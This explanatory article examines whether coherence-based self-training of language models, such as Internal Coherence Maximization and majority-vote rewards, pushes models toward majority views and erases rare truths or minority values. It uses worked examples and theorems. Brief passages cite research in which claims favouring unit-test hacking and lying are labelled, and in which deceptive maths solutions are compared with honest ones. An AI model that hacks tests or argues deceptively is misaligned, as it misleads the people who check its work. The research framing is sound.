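# Does self-training for coherence pull minority views and rare values toward the majority of the training text?

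## What coherence-based self-training is and what it could erase

Coherence-based self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model without outside labels. The model answers a large set of questions. A procedure then keeps the answers that fit together best, according to what the model learned from its original training text, and uses them as examples or training data. Researchers turned to these methods because human labels become unreliable on hard tasks, and a model trained on faulty labels copies the faults. The methods' effect on answers that were uncommon in the original text is less clear. Some of those answers are true, and some express values that only a minority of people hold.

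Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting it until it predicts each next piece of text well in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The result, before any later training, is a base model. It only assigns probabilities to continuations. Given "The capital of Australia is", a base model might put 80 percent on "Canberra" and 15 percent on "Sydney", because most people who write about Australia get this right and some don't. The model's probabilities before self-training are its prior.

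In ordinary post-training, people write sample answers for the model or pick the better of two. Self-training uses the model's own output instead. In the simplest version, developers ask the model for the capital of Australia a hundred times, take the most common answer and train the model to give it. The share of "Canberra" answers rises from 80 percent to nearly 100, so the model becomes more accurate. If most writers in the corpus had thought the capital was Sydney, the same procedure would have trained the model to answer "Sydney" nearly every time.

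Coherence-based methods compare whole answer sets, each with one answer to every question under consideration, rather than taking a vote on a single question. They favour sets in which the answers predict one another. In the formal theory, a set's coherence is its log-probability under the prior. Answers about where Australia's parliament sits and where the embassies are then support "Canberra" as the capital. A model that slightly favours "Sydney" when asked directly could still end up with "Canberra" if enough of what it learned elsewhere supports that answer.

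### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that much of the later work builds on. ICM handles questions with a few possible labels, usually true or false. Each item consists of a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this Claim is", which the base model completes with "True" or "False". The researchers supply the items but no labels.

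The score for a set of labels has two parts. To compute the first, mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the base model all the other items with their labels, and reads off the log-probability of the hidden one. It does this for every item and adds up the results:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ an item and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when the labels seem to apply one concept consistently. It can also be high when every item has the same label, since "True" is easy to predict after a long run of "True". The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts contradictions, which are pairs of labels that cannot both be correct, such as "True" on two different numerical answers to one maths problem. The total is U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D), where the weight α starts at 50 and the researchers sometimes lower it to 20 or 30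 to speed up the search.

A thousand true-or-false items allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, far too many to check, so ICM searches by trial and error:

1. It picks a few items at random, typically eight, and gives them random labels. With no labels at all, the base model has too little context to work out the task. With random labels on everything, the search tends to get stuck in a bad starting position.
2. It draws an item, whether labelled already or not, and proposes the label that the base model finds likeliest given all the others.
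3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the combination with the best score.
4. It compares the total score before and after. A change that raises the score stays. A change that lowers it stays with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the run goes on. Then it draws another item.

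The falling temperature comes from simulated annealing, an older search technique. The search accepts some changes that lower the score early on, while the labels are still mostly noise, and fewer of them later. Under the paper's settings, it accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 points about 82 percent of the time at the first step and about 21 percent of the time at the thousandth.

Step 3 matters a good deal for uncommon answers. It can replace an error already marked true with a correct claim drawn later, as Wen and colleagues illustrated with sums in the first version of the paper. Suppose the set contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked true, and the search draws "5 + 5 = 10". The two claims about 5 + 5 cannot both be true, so the algorithm compares keeping 8 and rejecting 10 with rejecting 8 and keeping 10. It chooses the second option because the three labels then fit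 a single concept, correct arithmetic.

But the base model determines the outcome of such contests. The appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper has an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Logical consistency requires only that one claim in each pair be true and the other false. Marking honesty and correct code as the harmless options produces zero contradictions, and so does marking lying and hacking. ICM arrives at the first labelling because the base model's concept of harmlessness, learned from the corpus, makes those labels more likely.

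Wen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ICM's labels came within about a percentage point of fine-tuning on the correct labels for maths solutions and common misconceptions. For judging helpfulness, it beat fine-tuning on crowdsourced human labels. An assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored as well on average when trained with ICM's labels as when trained with production-grade human labels. The version trained with ICM's labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

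This has been hard to reproduce. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the official code on the helpfulness data. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the run had labelled all 256 examples. They also found that much simpler procedures do nearly as well on some of the same data. Fine-tuning a base model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for maths and helpfulness, though not for common misconceptions. The worry about uncommon answers therefore applies to these simpler procedures too.

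### Labels in a prompt and changes to the model

ICM produces labels without changing the model, and how to use those labels is a separate choice. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use them only as examples in a prompt. They run ICM for a particular group, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party, and place the labelled examples before a new question. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay unchanged, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

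Fine-tuning on the labels changes the model's weights, and so changes the answers every later user gets. The same is true of the majority-vote reward, a related method that scores each question separately. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the most frequent answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this often recovers most of the gain from training on verified answers, even though a vote returns only the answer the model already gives most often and so adds no information about which answer is correct. They explain this by the fact that all questions share the same weights. At practical batch sizes, training on a question accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from training on the others. A wrong label therefore does harm mainly when the errors on many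 questions push the model in the same direction.

This makes damage to minority views harder to locate. A rare answer can become less likely even if nobody trained the model on its question, and it can persist even after losing a vote.

### Why the prior is the worry

In all these methods, the judgement about which answers are better comes from the prior. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who defend the approach, write in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in "unsupervised" improvement is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". People still choose the questions and describe the task, but the task description contains no answers. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Wen and colleagues note that ICM still needs this human input because the method gives only limited control over how the model ends up behaving.

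In its strongest form, the worry is that the procedure cannot detect an error that the corpus makes consistently. The answers that most writers gave support one another because the same writers gave them together, in the same documents. A rare answer starts with a low probability and then has to be consistent with related answers that conflict with it. Training on the selected labels would lower its probability further, and another round would start from that lower probability.

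The prior depends partly on how often people wrote something down. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares a language model's accuracy with the number of pretraining documents that contain the answer to each question. Accuracy is more than twice as high when the answer appears in more than fifty documents as when it appears in one to five. Earlier studies reviewed in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same dependence across a range of models. One of them describes "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. This could be a problem for coherence-based self-training, which scores each answer by how it fits with related answers.

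The prior also depends on who wrote the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three open models and sorted the English documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in the four pretraining sets, and 4.46 and 6.28 times as common in the two sets used for later training. Most documents leaned neither way; in the largest set, about 6 percent leaned left or right. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88), and the pattern was already present in most of the base models. We would expect this correlation if the documents caused the models' stances, but a correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that they did.

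Qiu and colleagues address a version of the objection, that the search might find any "coherent-but-false" set of answers, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned a great deal, so most such sets conflict with something it knows and score badly. They add that ideologies that were wrong in hindsight could almost always be recognised by their inconsistencies, as the moral defence of slavery could once the idea of universal human rights had spread. They leave open whether this is always enough to identify the right answers.

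The reply works well for conspiracy theories, because the corpus contains many rebuttals of them. The slavery example is more mixed. Opposition to slavery was once a minority position, and if consistency favoured it, a search for coherence might have raised it above the majority view instead of erasing it. But in Qiu and colleagues' account, the inconsistency was revealed by "incoming observations". Self-training on a fixed prior receives none, so it can reveal only conflicts that the corpus already contains.

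ICM's good results do not settle whether coherence can overrule the prior, because some of the improvement comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Base models often do no better than guessing on these benchmarks when asked without examples, and ICM raises their accuracy substantially. But when Shrivastava and colleagues gave base models four examples with random labels, which carry no information about the truth, accuracy still rose by about 10 percentage points on maths and 13 on misconceptions. They also caution that such methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

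### Rare correct beliefs and minority value positions

A rare correct belief is a true answer that the prior gives low probability. In the early 1980s, nearly all medical writing attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused them. A model pretrained on the text of that time would have given their answer very little weight. If self-training had then removed it, the model would have become factually wrong, and later evidence could have shown by how much.

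A minority value position is a minority's judgement on a question that facts can't settle, such as "Should the government do more to reduce inequality?" Mahbub and colleagues argue that where preferences differ between people and cultures, a single correct specification of values is ill-defined, so we can only ask whether a model represents a given group well. If self-training moves a model from an even split on the inequality question to a firm "yes", it changes whose view people get when they ask, but no benchmark could show that the model has made an error. Whether the change is acceptable is a question of fairness and representation, and it depends on what the model is for.

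"Erosion" therefore means different things for factual answers and for values. Most answers with a low prior probability are false, so a method that removes them is working as intended, even if it also removes a few true ones. The objection in that case is to the loss of those true answers and the harm that results. With values, the size of the majority is not evidence that it is right, and a rise in average accuracy cannot make up for the loss of minority values.

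The methods do not make this distinction themselves. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to maths problems with political value claims and had a range of techniques score every item for truth. A good technique would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50 percent would mean equal confidence about both. Every technique that worked without labels for the task itself stayed below 60 percent. They did not run ICM, which takes a lot of compute, but they did include a related method that takes less and feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. Even so, a procedure that is about as confident about political claims as about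 maths will label both as true or false.

### Three things that can happen to a view

A minority view could lose ground in any of three ways. The model's default answer, the one it is most likely to give when nobody specifies a point of view, may change. The spread of its answers may narrow, so that a hundred people asking the same question get fewer different replies. Or the model may lose the ability to express the view on request, even when someone describes it or gives examples.

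Each of these changes can happen alone. The invented figures below show this for a model that answers "yes" to the question about inequality 60 percent of the time before self-training.

| | "Yes", no viewpoint specified | "No", no viewpoint specified | "No", when asked to answer as an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Default answer changed | 40% | 60% | 95% |
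| Spread narrowed | 98% | 2% | 95% |
| Ability lost | 60% | 40% | 40% |

In the third row, the model still answers "yes" by default but gives the case against when asked, so only people who would not have thought to ask lose out. In the last row, asking the model to answer as an opponent no longer has any effect, and a test that never specified a viewpoint would not detect this.

A rare correct belief is usually not the model's default answer even before self-training, because the prior already favours something else. Self-training can still remove the belief's remaining share of the answers, and with it the chance that a checker or a persistent user finds it.

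Ordinary post-training of real models can similarly improve general capability while making a model worse at adapting to new information in its prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this ability to adapt from how many of the valid answers a model covers and how closely its answers match a target distribution, such as the opinions of a population. The study compared base models from three families with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. On tasks that require adapting to the prompt, such as predicting a person's survey answers from a few earlier ones, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general capability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen improvement and missed the loss. The study tested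 conventional post-training rather than self-training on coherent labels, so it is only weak evidence about how ICM would perform.

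## In theory, which answers the coherence objective prefers

A search for coherence does not simply pick the majority answer to each question. The definition of coherence that Qiu and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* determines what a perfect search would pick. Small worked examples can show which minority views such a search would keep and which it would remove.

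### Coherence as a sum of log-probabilities

Take a list of questions and one complete answer set. The model gives the first answer a probability. With the first answer in its context, it gives the second a probability, and so on down the list. Coherence, written χ, is the sum of the logarithms:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Coherence (χ) is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means the answers fit together better. For a model that obeyed the rules of probability exactly, χ would be the log-probability of the whole set of answers, and the order of the questions would not matter. Language models only approximate this, because the order of the examples in a prompt can affect their predictions. Qiu and colleagues leave open how large the error is.

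Coherence also measures description length. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable messages, and a message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. An answer set with a coherence of −10 takes 10 bits to write down for someone who already has the model, so maximising coherence means finding the answer set with the shortest description. An answer that the model expects with 99 percent probability adds about 0.01 bits, while one it expects with 1 percent probability adds about 6.6 bits.

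A setting called the inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the method favours short descriptions. The method draws each answer set with a probability proportional to 2^(βχ), or equivalently to its prior probability raised to the power β. At β = 1 this gives the prior, so every view keeps the share it had. As β grows, the most coherent set becomes more likely, and its probability approaches 1. In the idealised theory, any loss of minority views therefore comes from setting β above 1.

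To draw answer sets in these proportions, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique:

1. Pick one question at random and set its current answer aside.
2. Work out how probable each possible answer is given the current answers to all the other questions. Raise these probabilities to the power β and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Draw a new answer from the result and go back to step 1.

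After enough rounds, the procedure visits each answer set in proportion to 2^(βχ).

### A minority that beats a divided majority

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the objective with two questions: which sauce people use on burgers, and which sauce they dip their fries in. The prior below is invented and omits some tiny probabilities.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other | Total |
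|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Fries: other | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Total | 30% | 35% | 35% | 100% |

Mayonnaise is the least common answer to each question alone. But everyone who uses it on one food also uses it on the other, while the remaining 70 percent of people combine their sauces freely and form four equal groups of 17.5 percent. "Mayonnaise on both" therefore has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, against −2.51 for each of the other four combinations. Its share of the draws is 30 percent at β = 1, about 68 percent at β = 4 and 98 percent at β = 10.

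The objective favours the largest group of linked answers, which can differ from the majority answer on every question. Answers from a minority whose members agree with each other can score higher than those from a divided majority.

In divisions over values, by contrast, both sides often hold linked views. Suppose answers to ten policy questions come in two packages, one held by 60 percent of writers and the other by 40 percent. At β = 5, the larger package takes about 88 percent of the draws and the smaller one 12 percent. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help the minority, because all of a writer's answers can already be inferred from any one of them.

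An uncommon answer does worst when it is unrelated to every other question. Suppose the model assigns 10 percent probability to the true date of an obscure treaty and 90 percent to a common misprint, and its answers to other questions don't depend on the date. The true date then adds log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 to the coherence of any answer set, and the misprint adds −0.15, so the most coherent set contains the misprint. At β = 5, the true date appears in about 0.002 percent of draws.

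But an answer held by only 10 percent of people can score highest if it is linked to enough other answers. Suppose those people agree with one another on four further yes-or-no questions, while the other 90 percent split evenly and independently on all four. The majority then divides into sixteen sets of answers, each held by about 5.6 percent of people, so the minority's set is the most coherent. The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers had such links, for example to what biopsies would show and whether antibiotics would prevent relapses. These links could have helped the theory only if the model had already learned the right answers to those questions.

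This advantage does not depend on truth. The followers of a strict doctrine also agree with one another on many questions. The feature that makes a set of labels coherent may also have little to do with the question the researchers meant to ask. Canavan and colleagues used a range of methods to label statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, as true or false. In this data, accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. Except for one family of ensembles, every method they tested without labels for the task produced output that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. These methods included their lower-compute substitute for ICM. Canavan and colleagues attribute the result to political leaning being more salient to the model than accuracy, even though the prompt was about facts.

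In one test by Qiu and colleagues, a small group of answers changed the style of a larger one. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional answers, which hardly changed. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the set-up lightly cherry-picked, and two others gave less consistent results in the same direction. The test also measured style, not correctness. Still, the result fits poorly with one of their arguments for coherence, because one persona replaced the other. They argue that a model should integrate the opinions of all the personas in its training text instead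 of adopting whichever one is best represented in a given context.

### The search may not reach the best answer set

The shares above assume that the sampler runs long enough to reach them. Gibbs sampling changes one answer at a time, so to get from "mustard and ketchup" to "mayonnaise on both" it has to pass through a mixed set that almost nobody holds. Suppose each mixed set has a probability of 0.1 percent. A sampler that redraws the burger sauce while the fries have ketchup then switches to mayonnaise about 0.3 percent of the time at β = 1, and about once in two billion attempts at β = 4.

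A high β thus makes the winning bloc more dominant in theory, but it also makes that bloc harder to find. A search that starts among the majority's answers will tend to stay there, even if a more coherent minority position exists. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and recommend a moderate β. They claim only that each step takes little compute and that their runs reached high-coherence answer sets in a feasible number of rounds.

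### Debate, bootstrap and ICM

The theory also covers methods that researchers invented separately, such as debate, in which one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. If the copies take turns responding to each other, this is exactly Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode instead has both sides write at once, each answering the other's previous argument. Each side's arguments still settle to the right frequencies, but the two arguments in a pair no longer need to fit each other, so their statement that the result still holds is not quite correct.

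Simple bootstrap goes through the questions once, answering each with all the earlier answers in context, and never revises an answer. It matches coherence sampling exactly at β = 1 and approximately when β is close to 1. At higher values, the two methods can give completely different results. In the sauces example, bootstrap behaves much more like a vote on the first question. It draws the burger sauce with no answer about the fries in context, so a high β amplifies the differences between the burger sauces' separate shares of 30, 35 and 35 percent. At β = 10, bootstrap picks mayonnaise for both about 10 percent of the time, while coherence sampling does so 98 percent of the time.

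ICM's mutual predictability is a variant of the coherence objective that predicts each answer from all the others, not only from those before it. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when there are many questions and a few answers are enough to predict the rest. But the small remaining difference includes how popular a package is. In the earlier example of packages held by 60 and 40 percent of writers, coherence predicts the first answer without seeing any others, so the larger package scores log₂ 0.6 and the smaller one log₂ 0.4. Under mutual predictability, the other nine answers reveal the package, so the model predicts each answer with certainty and both packages score exactly zero, as would a package held by 1 percent of writers.

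Real views are never linked this perfectly, and when the links are loose, ICM's score favours the group of views that agree most closely. Popularity can still matter early in the search, when the context holds too few labels to outweigh the model's first guess. An isolated 10 percent answer does no better under ICM than under coherence sampling, because the other answers don't help predict it. The theory therefore suggests that ICM penalises a tightly linked minority less than coherence sampling does, but penalises a lone exception just as much.

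### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues first consider a learner that has correct labels for some of the questions. The learner chooses the answer set that maximises accuracy on those labels minus a penalty for the set's description length under some prior. By their Theorem 5.5, the prior that maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, as the number of labels grows, is the one closest to the distribution that generated the data. They argue that in practice this prior is a pretrained model.

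A higher floor does not imply higher accuracy. Qiu and colleagues say that none of their experiments compare coherence with other penalties, and that the advantage still lacks empirical support.

The theorem's definition of accuracy matters more for minority views. Accuracy is the chance that the learner's answer to a randomly chosen question matches one drawn from the data-generating distribution. If the data are what people say, this measures agreement with a randomly chosen person. The most coherent answer set isn't always the most accurate by this measure. Answering "mayonnaise" to both sauce questions is the most coherent choice, but it matches a random person's answer 30 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for "mustard" and "ketchup". A method can also score well without ever giving the answer of a 10 percent minority, since that minority supplies only a tenth of the answers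 it has to match.

For questions of fact, one could take the data-generating distribution to contain only true answers. Accuracy would then have its usual meaning. But a model trained on what people wrote would no longer obviously approximate that distribution on questions people commonly get wrong.

Proposition 5.4 shows what a rare truth costs. It fixes one true answer set and guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the learner's accuracy is at least

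1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ(truth) + log₂ e.

N is the number of labels. G, which the paper calls the optimality gap, grows as the true answers become less coherent under the prior. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 0.77 if the true answer set has a coherence of −10. It falls to about 0.36 at a coherence of −100 and reaches zero near −247.

Adding one true answer that the model considers improbable weakens the accuracy guarantee for the whole set. If coherence starts at −10 and the model assigns the added answer a probability of 1 percent, coherence falls to −16.6 and the guaranteed accuracy falls to about 0.72, even if the model predicts every other answer as well as before.

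These guarantees can be very loose. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the model gives each true answer a probability of 93 percent after seeing the earlier true answers. The coherence of the truth is then about −100, for which the proposition guarantees only 0.36. Yet a learner that went down the list and took the more likely answer each time would get all 1,000 right. A rare truth weakens the guarantee, but the formula is little help in predicting how often a method will actually miss it.

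### When there are no labels

The labels in Proposition 5.4 partly protect a rare truth, because if enough of them support it, the gain in labelled accuracy can outweigh the penalty for its long description. Methods like ICM have no such labels, so the objective reduces to coherence alone.

To explain how the pretrained prior can stand in for labels, Qiu and colleagues derive an identity that, in terms of ordinary probability, is Bayes' rule:

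log P(answers | corpus) = log P(corpus | answers) + log P(answers) − log P(corpus)

Because the last term is fixed, choosing answers that are coherent under a pretrained model is the same as choosing answers that are simple in themselves and make the corpus easy to predict. The second requirement resembles accuracy on labelled data, with the corpus as the labels. Conjecture 5.9 is that, with the right number of unlabelled questions, maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the penalised training described above. The conjecture is supported by a heuristic argument but has not been proved.

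Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little reason to expect the objective to prefer a rare correct belief, because the corpus would then determine which answers count as correct. If most documents attribute ulcers to stress, a set of answers that attributes them to a bacterium makes those documents harder to predict. The exception is a mistake that the corpus explains. A model trained on text about a popular misconception can predict that people will repeat it and still label it false.

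They also give a condition for the approach to work. The truth must be more coherent than an average answer set drawn from the prior, though it need not be the most likely answer to every question. They warn that when the condition fails, the method may settle on a coherent but false set. In the two-package example, an average draw has a coherence of −0.97 and the 40 percent package has −1.32, so the condition fails if the 40 percent package is correct. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the method finds the truth. With three packages at 45, 40 and 15 percent, the 40 percent package is more coherent than the average draw (−1.32 against −1.46), but the 45 percent package still wins as β grows.

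The method may also lose accuracy on narrow topics that the training text barely covered, which is where rare knowledge is likely to be. If developers run it on many questions about such a topic, the new questions can outnumber the relevant evidence in the corpus. Qiu and colleagues say the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large.

There is some evidence that true statements tend to predict one another better than lies do. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, then scored them with a much weaker model of 0.6 billion parameters. The weak model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored them one at a time, but the honest solutions in a group helped more to predict one another. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deceptive arguments have to avoid certain true statements, and that this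 shows up when a model sees them next to related work. A popular misconception is a harder case than a lie written on request, because whole communities have had time to make their other beliefs agree with it.

### The experiment on school maths

To test coherence as an objective, Qiu and colleagues ran Gibbs sampling with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Each run used 100 questions and 40 rounds. In the best-performing version, each round put the current answers to 25 random questions in the prompt as examples, then sampled new answers to the other 75. The procedure never used the correct answers or changed the model's weights.

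Over 100 runs, mean accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest early stopping as a remedy for pushing coherence too far, but that also requires the correct answers. In a second set of runs, accuracy on 200 questions that never appeared in the sampling rose from about 30 percent to between 38 and 40 percent.

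Meta reports 44.4 percent for the model on this benchmark, using different prompts and scoring. The gains may therefore come largely from getting the model to show what it can already do. The results are also averages, so they don't reveal how many correct answers the procedure lost, or whether those answers were uncommon.

The reported runs also did not use the pure coherence objective. In preliminary runs that did, the researchers saw unstable results and occasional mode collapse, in which the sampler settles on a narrow range of answers. They suspect that it was moving toward answer sets with high coherence and low accuracy. To reduce this, they changed the rule for drawing a new answer. Half of the probability comes from the model with the current examples in its prompt, and half from the model with the initial context:

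new answer ~ ½ p(answer | current examples) + ½ p(answer | initial context)

The change made collapse less frequent and the runs more consistent. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model. The change also sets a minimum probability for rare answers. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being drawn from the initial context keeps at least a 5 percent chance every time its question comes up, however strongly the current examples favor other answers. This minimum comes from the mixing, not from coherence, and the researchers added the mixing because coherence alone had worked badly.

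Using an instruction-tuned model also departs from the theory, which favours a base model as the prior. In a separate comparison, Qiu and colleagues measured how well coherence tracked the quality of eight chatbots' answers, using as their measure of quality the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As the prior model grew, the match improved most for base models and least for models trained on human preferences. Because the ratings come from votes, a prior could match them well by reproducing the voters' mistakes.

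### Coherence as consistency across phrasings

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) defines coherence more narrowly. A model is coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to inputs that are equivalent for the task, such as a question and its paraphrase. The method replaces the original model with the nearest coherent one, a step called projection. It measures distance with a Bregman divergence, one of a family of measures that includes squared distance and relative entropy, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

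Projection treats a minority answer very differently from coherence sampling at a high β. If a model gives a view 10 percent probability under every phrasing of a question, it is already coherent in projection's sense, so projection leaves that probability unchanged. Projection doesn't push the model toward a single answer or require answers to different questions to support one another.

Mohri and colleagues prove that the projection brings a model closer to the ideal one if the ideal model is itself coherent. The improvement is at least as large as the distance the projection moves the model. But the guarantee averages the error over the distribution of prompts, so common ways of asking count for more than rare ones.

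A small example shows how the average error can fall while a minority's error rises. Suppose 90 percent of people ask a question in everyday words, and the model gives them the true answer 20 percent of the time. The other 10 percent use a technical phrasing and get the true answer 80 percent of the time. With relative entropy as the measure, the projection gives both groups the true answer about 25 percent of the time. The average error, measured as the negative log-probability of the truth, falls from 1.47 to 1.39, as the theorem guarantees. But the error for people who use the technical phrasing rises from 0.22 to 1.39, because the projection gives more weight to the more common wording.

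The outcome also depends on which inputs the developers treat as equivalent. Suppose one person asks whether the government should do more to reduce inequality, and another asks how an opponent would answer that question. If the developers counted these prompts as paraphrases, the model would have to answer both alike and could no longer express the minority view on request. The ideal model would then not count as coherent, and the first guarantee would no longer apply.

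A second theorem allows the ideal model to be slightly incoherent, as long as its distance from coherence is small compared with how far the projection moves the original model. For relative entropy, how small depends on the probability of the least likely answer. If every answer has a probability of at least 1 percent, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the ideal model's distance from coherence is less than about 1/40,000 of the distance the projection moves the original model. If the least likely answer has a probability of 0.1 percent, that fraction becomes a hundred times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the projection may well help when it isn't met, but the proof gives the least assurance for models that still assign some probability to very uncommon answers.

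## In theory, how anchoring to a prior differs from sharpening it

"Regularizing toward the prior" can describe two operations that treat minority answers differently. Anchoring penalises a model for moving away from its prior, so an answer that starts with 10 percent of the probability tends to stay near 10 percent. Sharpening moves probability onto the answers the prior already favours, so the same answer becomes less likely. Coherence sampling with β above 1 is a form of sharpening. Qiu and colleagues added some anchoring to their sampler by mixing predictions from the initial context back in. Many training methods combine the two, and some that look like anchoring mostly sharpen.

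### What a KL penalty charges for

Developers usually anchor a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy. For a trained model π and a prior π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

This penalty is much smaller for dropping a rare answer than for promoting one. Suppose the prior assigns 90 percent probability to one answer and 10 percent to another. The penalty is 0.51 for raising the minority answer to 50 percent and 0.11 for removing it. For removing an answer that started at 1 percent, the penalty is only 0.01. The formula weights each answer by how often the trained model gives it, so an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum.

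### The best trade between reward and penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward function R scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly the prior holds the model back. (Most papers call it β, which here stands for the inverse temperature in coherence sampling.) The distribution that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

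π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, in which the reward is evidence that revises the prior. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive from the formula that the new odds between two answers are the prior odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / λ). At λ = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

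For the 90/10 prior, the minority answer ends up with these shares:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers earn the same | 10% | 10% |
| The majority answer earns 1 more | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
| The minority answer earns 1 more | 45% | 99.96% |

At λ = 0.5, anchoring keeps the minority answer from vanishing when its reward is lower than the majority answer's, but it also limits how much the minority answer gains when its reward is higher. A minority answer that starts at 10 percent needs a reward advantage of λ · ln 9, or 1.1, to become as likely as the majority answer. One that starts at 1 percent needs 2.3. Lowering λ increases the effect of reward differences, so a minority answer can become the most likely answer if its reward is high enough, or nearly disappear if its reward is low.

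The first row is the same for every λ. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two answers are equally correct and earn equal rewards, no penalty weight makes the rarer one more likely relative to the more common one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum leaves some probability on every answer that had any under the prior, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is strictly true, since none of those answers falls to zero probability, but an answer with a 0.0005 percent share would appear about once in 200,000 responses, and hardly any user would see it.

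In self-training, the reward often depends on the prior. The majority-vote reward, for example, gives 1 to the majority answer and 0 to every other answer, so a minority answer is always in the second row of the table, whether it is true or false.

Some researchers have hoped to protect variety by reversing the penalty to KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the model drops an answer completely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this version too. At λ = 0.5, their formula gives the minority answer a probability of 3.4 percent instead of 1.5 percent when the majority answer's reward is higher by 1, and 59 percent instead of 45 percent when the minority answer's reward is higher by 1. The minority answer gets somewhat more probability in both cases, but equal rewards still leave the prior's ratio unchanged.

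### Sharpening, with the model as its own judge

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training can help, even though it can't create information the model doesn't already have, because models are often better at judging a response than at producing one. Computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the most probable complete response can be intractable because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A model can therefore contain good answers that it rarely gives.

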